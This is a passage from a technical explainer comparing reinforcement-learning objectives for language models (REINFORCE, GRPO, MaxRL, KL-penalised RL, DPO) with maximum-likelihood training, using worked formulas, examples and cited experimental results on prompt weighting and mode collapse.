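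How good the approximation is depends on the prompt's pass rate $p$. The $k$-th term contributes $(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla_\theta p$. At a pass rate of 0.5, the terms are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on times $\nabla_\theta p$, and the first makes up half the total. At a pass rate of 0.01, each term is only 1% smaller than the one before, and the first makes up a hundredth of the total.

MaxRL estimates more of the series with a small change to REINFORCE. For $N$ rollouts of which $K$ are correct, REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the correct ones and divides by $N$. MaxRL divides by $K$, and makes no update if $K=0$. Whenever at least one rollout succeeds, the expected result is exactly $\nabla_\theta\log p$. Since this happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, the expected update overall is

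$$\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac1k\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k.$$

Using more rollouts makes REINFORCE's gradient estimate less noisy without changing its objective. In MaxRL, the number of rollouts also determines the objective, which is the same as REINFORCE's with one rollout and approaches maximum likelihood as the number of rollouts goes to infinity.

The version Tajwar and colleagues train with also subtracts a baseline. Its advantage is $(r_i-\bar r)/\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, so it is GRPO with the standard deviation replaced by the mean. When two of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 3 and each wrong one gets −1, compared with 1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. Because this version skips groups without a success, it matches the first $N-1$ terms of the series instead of the first $N$.

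### How much each prompt counts

For a 0/1 reward and fresh rollouts, the expected gradient of each of these methods has the form $\mathbb{E}_x[\,w(p)\,\nabla_\theta p\,]$, and the methods differ only in the weight $w(p)$. Since $\nabla_\theta p=p\,\nabla_\theta\log p$, each method is also next-token prediction on correct rollouts, with the prompt counted $p\,w(p)$ times. This product is the prompt's effective weight. The table compares a prompt that the model solves half the time with one that it solves once in a hundred attempts:

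| Method | $w(p)$ | Effective weight | At $p=0.5$ | At $p=0.01$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $1$ | $p$ | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50:1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ | 1 | 0.10 | 10:1 |
| MaxRL, 8 rollouts | $(1-(1-p)^8)/p$ | $1-(1-p)^8$ | 0.996 | 0.077 | 13:1 |
| Maximum likelihood | $1/p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1:1 |

Under REINFORCE, the easier prompt supplies 50 times as much of the "corpus" as the harder one. MaxRL with eight rollouts reduces this ratio to about 13:1. An imbalance remains because eight rollouts on the harder prompt usually include no correct one. With 128 rollouts, the ratio falls to 1.4:1. In terms of the first section's template, REINFORCE and maximum likelihood train on the same completions but with a different mix of prompts.

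Davis and Recht express the same choice as a transform $h$ of the pass rate, where $h'(p)=w(p)$ and each method maximises the average of $h(p)$ over prompts. For REINFORCE, $h$ is the pass rate itself. For rejection sampling, which trains on the average over the correct rollouts, $h$ is close to the logarithm. For GRPO, it is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, and dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give approximately the log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$.

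Their result covers any method in which a rollout's weight depends only on its own reward and on how many of the other rollouts are correct. Let $b_s$ be the weight of a correct rollout when $s$ of the other $M-1$ are correct, and $a_s$ the weight of a wrong one. Then

$$w(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{M-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{M-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{M-1-s}.$$

This formula applies to GRPO in practice, where the standard deviation comes from a small group of rollouts. With eight rollouts per prompt, it gives an effective ratio of about 36:1 between the two prompts. So at that group size, GRPO is much closer to plain REINFORCE than the usual expression $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ implies.

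Davis and Recht also describe a procedure that targets $\log p$ exactly by sampling until a set number of correct answers has appeared. If the only "correct" answer is the text in a dataset, this is ordinary supervised learning, done by generating text until it matches. They call this sampling procedure not very practical, for the reason illustrated by the 100-token passage in the previous section.

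### Experiments with MaxRL

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is available for comparison. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet. One run used cross-entropy on the labels. The other runs sampled labels from the network and gave a reward of 1 for each sample that matched the correct label. The untrained network's pass rate was about 0.1%, and REINFORCE made almost no progress from there. GRPO did better, and MaxRL came close to cross-entropy once it had 1,024 or more samples per image. This is good evidence that the equivalence holds in practice, although MaxRL needed many samples per image, while cross-entropy needs each label only once.

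The next two tests used language-model architectures on tasks without an exact alternative. One trained a 3-million-parameter transformer to solve 17×17 mazes drawn from a set of a million. The other trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model, for 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both used 128 rollouts per prompt. In the table, PKPO maximises pass@16 directly, and RLOO is REINFORCE with the mean reward of the other rollouts as its baseline.

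| | Maze, pass@1 | Maze, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| RLOO | not in this comparison | not in this comparison | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL's lead on GSM8K is small for a single attempt and very large for many. It also beat PKPO at pass@16 on both tasks, even though PKPO maximises pass@16. The choice of objective evidently affects how well training proceeds, as well as what it optimises.

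The largest runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and 1,000 updates. The claim that MaxRL is up to 20 times more efficient than GRPO comes from these runs and refers to sampling after training, not to training itself. With a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, the MaxRL models needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models on four main benchmarks, and up to 20.5 times fewer on four additional ones. This advantage does not carry over to uses without a checker. When a majority vote among thousands of samples decided each answer, the 4-billion-parameter MaxRL model scored 74.0 on MATH-500 and the GRPO model scored 72.4. On AIME 2025, a competition paper with 30 problems, they scored 26.7 and 23.3, a difference of one problem.

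### Whether likelihood is the right weighting

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform over the pass rate itself. With a single question, maximizing any increasing transform of the pass rate is equivalent to maximizing the pass rate. With many questions and a flexible enough model, every such transform has the same optimum, which puts all the probability on correct answers. They compare the choice of transform to choosing between log loss and hinge loss in classification, where the better option varies by task. MaxRL's experiments don't contradict this, but they show that a shared optimum can matter little in practice, since REINFORCE on ImageNet never got near the optimum it shares with cross-entropy.

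They also object to the name. Maximising $\log p$ is maximum likelihood in the ordinary sense only if the prompt has a single correct answer. The description fits reasonably well for a mathematics problem with one final answer, because the answer is the observed data, the reasoning is hidden, and $p$ is the total probability of all lines of reasoning that lead to that answer. For a programming task, many different programs pass the tests, so the only observation is that the tests passed, and the objective doesn't train the model to match the frequencies of any real text.

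In *RL2ML* (May 2026), Zheng makes the weighting adjustable, with $w(p)=p^{-\gamma}$. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary RL, $\gamma=1$ gives maximum likelihood, and larger values put even more weight on hard prompts. At $\gamma=1.5$, the prompt with a 0.01 pass rate has about seven times the effective weight of the prompt with a 0.5 pass rate. Zheng derives an unbiased estimator for any $\gamma$ and shows that its noise grows with $\gamma$. With eight rollouts and $\gamma=1.5$, if only one rollout succeeds, the estimator multiplies the average gradient of the correct rollouts by 2.2, even though that average comes from a single rollout. The best $\gamma$ depends on the evaluation metric, on how easily training changes each prompt's pass rate, and on the noise. The paper contains no training runs.

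Zheng also warns that changing the weights changes the size of the updates, so when objectives are compared at one learning rate, one can look better only because its steps are bigger. This applies to Tajwar and colleagues' language-model runs, because the methods shared settings and MaxRL had the larger gradients. But on GSM8K, MaxRL improved more slowly than GRPO at first and overtook it after about 30 passes, which bigger steps alone wouldn't explain.

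Two more experiments suggest that a weight of $1/p$ mainly improves coverage. Song and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MaxRL, compared it with REINFORCE on a 0.76-billion-parameter model in six settings that mixed in some static data. MaxRL had higher mathematics pass@32 in all six, by 1.5 to 4.1 points, but REINFORCE had higher pass@1 in four. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested a range of weightings on models of 7 to 35 billion parameters and found that pass@100 was highest when training concentrated on prompts with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.4. Maximum likelihood emphasizes much harder prompts.

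### Older versions of the idea

Fitting a model to its own successes is much older than language models. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical method from 1977 for data with a hidden part, alternates between using the current model to estimate how probable each hidden value is given the observations and refitting the model to those hidden values. Tajwar and colleagues describe MaxRL in the limit of many samples as EM, where the observation is that the answer was correct and the hidden part is the rollout. Reward-weighted regression, which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal applied to robot control in 2007, weights each action by its reward and refits the policy. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) classes this method as an EM algorithm.

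EM completes each refit before it updates the target, whereas MaxRL takes one gradient step. If a model can fit the target exactly, one complete refit would raise a prompt's pass rate to 1, because the success-conditioned distribution contains no wrong answers. Random environments are harder because an action can succeed by luck. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact refitting still can't make performance worse in these environments, and that it gives the largest improvement available within a limited distance from the old policy, with the limit set by the data. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* shows that, for a broad class of problems, repeated refitting converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy had some probability of taking.

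### A target that depends on the model

That restriction to the initial policy's actions points to the largest difference from pretraining. A pretraining corpus is fixed and can contain text that the model would almost never write, whereas the success-conditioned distribution changes after every update and contains only text that the model can already produce. This distribution doesn't exist if the pass rate is zero, and a batch will rarely contain a sample from it if the pass rate is tiny. Davis and Recht conclude that training can't progress with any version of the policy gradient if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

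Freezing the generator makes the target an ordinary dataset. The trainer can sample from a fixed model, keep the correct answers and run next-token prediction on them until training converges. Song and colleagues include this case in their framework, but point out that the update then generally differs from the MaxRL gradient of the current model. The identity holds exactly only while the model trains on its own latest output.

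### Baselines and negative advantages

Most RL methods also push wrong answers down, although on fresh rollouts the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. Let $\nabla_S$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over correct rollouts and $\nabla_F$ the average over wrong ones. The average over all rollouts is zero, so

$$p\,\nabla_S=-(1-p)\,\nabla_F.$$

Making correct answers more likely and making wrong answers less likely are the same update in expectation. In the three-completion example, $\nabla_F$ is $(-0.1,\,-0.3,\,0.4)$, and multiplying it by −0.6 gives $(0.06,\,0.18,\,-0.24)$, the REINFORCE update from before. REINFORCE learns only from correct rollouts with a baseline of 0 and only from wrong ones with a baseline of 1, but the expected gradient is the same. Decugis and colleagues use this equivalence to sort more than twenty published methods by whether they change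 the objective or, like RLOO, only change the baseline.

The equality holds for the plain gradient, but most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. When a token appears in no rollout in the batch, every correct rollout slightly lowers its probability and every wrong one slightly raises it. These pushes cancel if the advantages sum to zero. Otherwise a tiny net push remains, and Adam can enlarge it to a full-sized step. Decugis and colleagues derive this effect and use it to explain why the baseline changed the randomness of the model's output in their runs. A later section covers those experiments with the other evidence on negative examples.

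The equality also fails when the rollouts come from another model or from an older version of the same one. Suppose an older version of the example model, with probabilities $(0.1,\,0.3,\,0.6)$, generated the rollouts, and training keeps reusing them. Without a baseline, this is next-token prediction on a filtered corpus, and the updates shrink to zero as the model approaches $(0.25,\,0.75,\,0)$. With a baseline of 0.4, the weights are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.4, and the logits move by $(0.06,\,0.18,\,-0.24)$ at every step, whatever the model's current probabilities. The wrong answer's log-probability therefore falls without limit, and the second correct answer's probability approaches 1 while the first's approaches 0. Next-token prediction doesn't have this effect on any corpus, because its updates shrink to zero as the model comes to match the text.

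*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that a baseline changes what the model learns from old data. Lowering the baseline by a constant adds that constant to every rollout's weight. This is equivalent to adding some next-token prediction on all the old rollouts, including the wrong ones, and it pulls the model back towards the dataset. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports the opposite case, in which plain REINFORCE with negative rewards got substantially worse as the data became more off-policy.

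### Clipping and graded rewards

GRPO's division by the standard deviation fits the likelihood form because, with fresh rollouts, it only changes the weight on each prompt. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the division because it inflates these weights. The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is about 10 at a pass rate $p$ of 0.01 and also at 0.99, where the likelihood weight is only 1.01.

GRPO and its predecessor PPO use clipping to limit how far a token's probability moves on one batch, and this doesn't fit the maximum-likelihood form. Clipping drops a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in the direction that its advantage favours. The weights then differ between tokens of the same rollout and depend on how much the model has changed since it generated them. Song and colleagues list clipping and penalties for moving away from the original model among the features that need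 not correspond to any fixed target. Tajwar and colleagues avoided the issue by making one update per batch, so that clipping never took effect.

Rewards between 0 and 1 have more than one natural likelihood form. Expected reward corresponds to a target proportional to $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$, so an answer with reward 0.5 counts half as much as an equally probable one with reward 1. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat every possible threshold as a separate pass mark and maximise the average log-probability of exceeding it:

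$$J=\int_0^1\log\Pr\big(r(x,y)>\tau\big)\,d\tau.$$

With a 0/1 reward, every pass mark defines the same event, so the objective is the same as MaxRL's. In a group of three rollouts with rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the method gives them weights of about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.72, while weights proportional to reward would be 0.12, 0.29 and 0.59. On locating objects in images, the method matched supervised training on the true positions.

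The translation is ambiguous because adding a constant to every reward can change the target without changing the expected update. Giving correct answers a reward of 2 and wrong ones a reward of 1, instead of 1 and 0, is the same as moving the baseline, so REINFORCE's expected update on fresh rollouts stays the same. But in the three-completion example the target becomes $(0.14,\,0.43,\,0.43)$, with an effective weight of 1.4 on the prompt. The same RL update is therefore equivalent both to next-token prediction on correct answers only and to next-token prediction on a corpus in which 43% of the answers are wrong.

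## What distribution each objective leads to

The success-conditioned distribution changes whenever the model does, so knowing it isn't enough to predict where training will end up. One common variant of RL, which penalises moving away from the base model (the model before RL began), has a fixed target. The penalty doesn't fit the previous section's maximum-likelihood form, but with it RL minimises a KL divergence, as next-token prediction does, though in the opposite direction.

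### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence between two distributions is an average log-ratio, and it depends on which of them supplies the samples. With $p$ as the target and $\pi$ as the model, the forward and reverse versions are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\Big].$$

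Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the distributions are equal. Forward KL is the cross-entropy $\mathbb{E}_p[-\log\pi]$ minus the entropy of $p$. Training can't change the entropy of $p$, so next-token prediction, which minimises the cross-entropy, also minimises forward KL to the distribution of the training text.

Forward KL becomes very large if the target often produces something to which the model assigns almost no probability. This pushes the model to cover everything in the text, even if it also produces some things the text doesn't contain. Reverse KL averages over the model's own output, so an answer that the model never gives adds nothing to it. It heavily penalises output that the target excludes, but only lightly penalises a model for missing whole regions of the target, called modes. Mode collapse means losing all but a few modes.

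### The target of RL with a penalty

Let $\pi_0$ be the base model, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. RL with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Writing $R$ as $\beta\log e^{R/\beta}$ puts everything inside one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z,\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

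The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ sum to one. Since it doesn't depend on $\pi$, maximising $J$ is the same as minimising the reverse KL to $\pi^*$, which is the base model reweighted by reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the base model gives them probabilities $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$, and the last two are correct, so the rewards are $(0,\,1,\,1)$. With $\beta=0.5$, each correct answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^2\approx 7.39$. The weights become $(0.6,\,2.22,\,0.74)$, and rescaling gives a target of about $(0.17,\,0.62,\,0.21)$. A model that never gives the third answer and keeps the other two in the same ratio as the target has infinite forward KL to this target, but its reverse KL is 0.23.

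As $\beta$ approaches 0, the target approaches $(0,\,0.75,\,0.25)$, the base model's distribution conditioned on success. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, of all distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the base model, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\cdot\,\|\,\pi_0)$. At exactly $\beta=0$ there is no unique target, because $(0,\,0.75,\,0.25)$, $(0,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(0,\,1,\,0)$ all earn an expected reward of 1 and so score equally on the objective. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves the same result for any set of correct answers.

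A static corpus can have the same target distribution if we sample answers from the base model, keep every correct one, and keep each wrong one with probability $e^{-2}$, about 13.5%. The remaining answers follow the distribution $(0.17,\,0.62,\,0.21)$. Next-token prediction on this corpus and RL with $\beta=0.5$ then have the same optimum, which supports the claim that the two methods differ in their data. But both methods produce this distribution only if the model can represent it and training reaches the optimum.

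### Fixed and moving targets

RL now has two descriptions: forward KL to a target that moves at each step, and reverse KL to a fixed target. The gradient of the penalised objective shows how they fit together:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big].$$

At the first step, the model is identical to the base model, so the log-ratio between them is zero and the update is REINFORCE. This update moves the logits in the same direction as cross-entropy training on the success-conditioned distribution.

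Later steps differ because the penalty lowers the bracket for answers that have become more likely and raises it for those that have become less likely. At $\pi^*$ the bracket equals $\beta\log Z$, or 0.63, for all three answers, so it acts as a baseline and the update is zero. Without the penalty, the target changes with the model. The second answer starts out three times as likely as the third, so its logit initially rises three times as fast, and its share of the next success-conditioned distribution is larger. If each answer has its own logit and the steps are small, the second answer's share of the correct probability grows from 75% to about 96% by the time the pass rate reaches 99%.

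*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) includes a proof that, in this idealised setting, the correct answer that starts out most likely eventually ends up with all the probability. The setting leaves out clipping, the optimiser and parameter sharing between answers. Both correct answers earn the same reward, so the concentration comes from how training proceeds. Refitting the model completely before recomputing the target, as EM does, would keep the split at 75 to 25.

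*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. This brings back the $1/\pi$ factor from next-token prediction. If the factor is held constant during the step, the expected update is $\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which is the update for a corpus that contains each answer in proportion to its reward. The example therefore has four possible endpoints:

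| Training from $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction on the base model's correct answers | $(0,\,0.75,\,0.25)$ |
| RL with a penalty, $\beta=0.5$ | $(0.17,\,0.62,\,0.21)$ |
| RL without a penalty | $(0,\,1,\,0)$ |
| RL without a penalty, reward divided by probability | $(0,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ |

The first and third rows differ only in whether the trainer replaces the corpus as the model changes. "Same objective, different data" is therefore a fair description of RL without a penalty, if "data" includes the schedule for refreshing it. Saving all the correct rollouts from a run and training on them in one batch would train the model towards a different distribution.

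### When the two directions disagree

If a model can't represent the target distribution, the two directions of KL lead to different approximations of it. Dymetman constructed an example small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the third. The base model doesn't have this restriction and produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time.

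Fitting this restricted model to the correct sequences by forward KL kept its probability spread over all of them, but it produced a correct sequence only 39% of the time. RL with a small penalty made it almost always correct by concentrating its probability on sequences that repeat one symbol. At $\beta=0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, leaving little for the other six correct sequences, which make up about 49% of the target. At $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone.

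GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute the usual explanation. They argue that "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe restricted models, and that a flexible model can reach the same optimum in either direction. For them, the problem is the target. Its log-ratio for any two answers is

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

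When two answers have equal rewards, the target distribution keeps the base model's ratio between them at every $\beta$, so the less likely answer stays less likely. If their rewards differ, a weak penalty makes the target heavily favor the one with the higher reward. At $\beta=0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$.

Penalising forward KL to the base model instead doesn't solve this. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) bounds the probability left for every strategy except the best one, and with the same two numbers that probability is at most 1%. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this version of RL doesn't in general minimise forward KL to any fixed target, so changing the direction of the penalty doesn't turn RL into next-token prediction.

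They tested the theory by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarding both answers equally. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, the more likely answer under the base model. Limited capacity can't explain this, because the model could easily represent any split between two digits. The target doesn't fully explain it either, since it keeps the base model's ratio and some runs settled on 2. The drift described above would produce this result if chance pushed 2 ahead early in a run. Dymetman found a similar collapse in the toy problem when $\beta$ was small, even with a model that could represent the target exactly. Starting from the solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse.

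To remedy this, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of rarer correct answers until the target gives all correct answers the same probability. In the three-answer example with $\beta=0.5$, the third answer would get an extra reward of $0.5\log 3$, or 0.55, and the target would become $(0.12,\,0.44,\,0.44)$. With this change, many of the runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often and still earned high rewards.

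There is also evidence that the direction of KL matters even when the target stays the same. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed target, the base model's distribution restricted to correct proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. It then varied the objective gradually from forward to reverse KL. Of the methods compared, its method proved the most theorems within 256 attempts when the objective was close to forward KL, and was the most accurate on a single attempt when it was close to reverse KL. In the language-model runs analysed in *ARMOR* (2026), a stronger reverse-KL penalty sharply reduced reverse KL to the base model, but forward KL fell much more slowly. This is consistent with the trained model having dropped some of the base model's answers.

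On-policy sampling is compatible with either direction of KL. Kruszewski and colleagues' method can minimise forward KL using the current model's own rollouts, by weighting each one by $p(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, where $p$ is the target. If the rollouts come from the frozen base model instead, the method reduces to next-token prediction on that model's correct answers.

### What samples alone can train

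Pretraining seems to have little choice about which direction of KL to minimize. In the blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL*, Kotha (October 2025) points out that pretraining has samples from its target but can't compute the target's probabilities. RL can compute the target's probability for any answer up to the constant $Z$, as $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, but has no ready supply of samples from the target. By this account, each method uses the direction of KL that suits the form in which its target is available.

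Kotha supports this with a proof about $f$-divergences, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL. Each has the form $\sum_y \pi(y)\,f\big(p(y)/\pi(y)\big)$ for some convex function $f$. Writing $t=p(y)/\pi(y)$ and averaging over samples from the target, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\Big(\frac{f(t)}{t}-f'(t)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big].$$

The trainer can compute $\pi(y)$ but not $p(y)$, so the weight in the round brackets must not depend on $t$. Setting it to a constant $c$ gives $f'(t)-f(t)/t=-c$, whose solutions are $f(t)=-c\,t\log t+Kt$ for any constant $K$. The $Kt$ term only adds a constant to the divergence, so forward KL is the only candidate left.

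The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the estimate weights each sampled text separately, so it proves less than Kotha's statement that no other $f$-divergence has a gradient computable from samples. The gradient of the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_y p(y)^2/\pi(y)-1$, can be estimated from pairs of samples, because it depends on $p(y)^2$, the chance that two independent samples both equal $y$. A trainer could update only when two samples match, but long passages almost never match, so this exception has no practical use for pretraining. Training a second network to estimate $p/\pi$ from samples of both also gets around the restriction, but only approximately. As Kotha notes, the proof also doesn't cover measures outside the $f$-divergence family. One of these is the squared difference between distributions, which the Brier score minimises using samples alone.

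If the target's probabilities were known, RL could target the text distribution too. A reward of $\beta\log\big(p(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$ makes $\pi^*$ equal $p$, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to make RL's optimum a chosen mixture of two bell curves. One could then hold the target fixed and change only the direction of KL. Kotha and a collaborator did something close to this by accident when they minimised reverse KL in some early pretraining experiments. The models rapidly collapsed. They had lower reverse KL and higher forward KL than models trained the usual way, and their outputs were much more alike. The post is an informal report with no model sizes or figures, but it suggests that the right target doesn't by itself prevent collapse.

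### Two routes from the same preferences

In RL from human feedback, developers start from a fixed set of comparisons between answers. They can train a reward model on the comparisons and then run RL against it, or they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why RL with a reward model often works better than DPO, even though sampling from a model can't add any information about people's preferences.

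Reward modeling and DPO both usually assume that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r$ is a reward. Reward modeling fits $r$ by maximum likelihood. DPO uses the same likelihood but, if we ignore the base model's term, replaces $r(y)$ with the language model's log-probability, $\log\pi(y)$.

Suppose the functions the reward model can express are exactly the log-probabilities of policies the network can represent. Its best fit is then $r=\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct training would find. The target of RL with a bonus for randomness is proportional to $e^r$, which equals $\hat\pi$, so both routes lead to the same policy. The proof requires exact optimisation at both stages. If RL penalises moving away from the base model, the proof also requires that the network can represent two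 policies: the best of all possible policies for the preference likelihood alone, and the best for DPO.

The likelihood in this theorem is the likelihood of the preference labels, so the theorem doesn't equate RL with next-token prediction on text. A smaller result in the same paper comes closer to doing so, for a method that raises the probability of demonstrations and lowers the probability of the model's own samples. In the method's linear form, the expected update equals that of SFT because the part from the model's own samples averages to zero.

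Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction on Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of open models. In the online runs, the model wrote 25 summaries for each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The offline runs used the human comparisons directly. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summary beat one written by a person, and the later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, in per cent:

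| | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not in this comparison |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Every DPO run used the same loss and hyperparameters, and the reward model learned from the same comparisons as offline DPO. The online advantage therefore came from different training pairs. This is good evidence that data can matter when the objective stays fixed, although producing the better data required the model's own samples and a separate reward model.

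More text doesn't seem to explain the advantage of online training, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. The advantage also remained when all the original comparisons came from the SFT model, so the variety of the human dataset wasn't the main cause.

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A model that learns to judge can learn a simple rule, and RL then searches only for policies that are optimal under simple rules. Direct training has to learn something more complicated, because each token's log-probability must reflect how good the rest of the answer could be. In their tests, reward models that scored whole summaries predicted held-out preferences better than ones built from token log-probabilities. Small reward models also picked the best of several summaries about as well as large ones, even when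 a much larger model had written the summaries.

If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. In a test with two-word summaries, offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO won 23.2%. In a second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the model can't see. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO scored 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358.

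Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve the writing. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the reference may simply be inaccurate, in which case RL against it wouldn't help even if an accurate judge were simple. The hypothesis also predicts that direct training would catch up given enough comparisons. Swamy and colleagues could test this only on smaller fractions of their dataset, and the online advantage stayed at about 10 to 12 points throughout.

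## Whether the model's outputs change what it sees next

In the summarisation experiments, DPO worked better on pairs the model had written itself than on a fixed dataset. Self-written text also changes the contexts in which the model learns. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts splits into one term per token, and its direction determines where the preceding tokens come from:

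$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\big],$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\big].$$

Next-token prediction minimises the forward KL divergence, so the model learns only in contexts from the training text. In RL, the model learns in contexts that include its own earlier outputs.

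### One-step episodes and whole rollouts

Suppose a training text contains the line "8 × 7 = 56, and 280 + 56 = 336", and the model gives "54" a probability of 0.3 after the first equals sign. Next-token prediction lowers that probability. With teacher forcing, the context for the next prediction contains "56" whatever the model would have written, so each token is a separate one-step episode, as in the policy-gradient form of cross-entropy.

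The model writes "54" in three rollouts out of ten, and every later token in those rollouts depends on it. If the model continues the calculation as usual, it gets 334 and a reward of 0. If it writes "wait, 8 × 7 is 56", it can still reach 336 and get a reward of 1. RL can therefore make the correction more likely, provided the model sometimes writes it already. Next-token prediction on this text gives the model no practice at correcting the mistake, because the mistake never appears in the context. Large corpora do contain people's mistakes and corrections, so a pretrained model has seen some errors corrected, but not necessarily the ones it tends to make.

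Training on whole rollouts also credits a token for the outcomes it leads to. Suppose 80% of the solutions in a corpus do the multiplication mentally and 20% write out the steps, while the model gets 50% right when it multiplies mentally and 90% right when it writes out the steps. Next-token prediction reproduces the 80:20 split, for a pass rate of 58%. RL moves the model towards writing out the steps. The corpus can't show which method works better for the model, since it records the choices of writers whose abilities differ from the model's.

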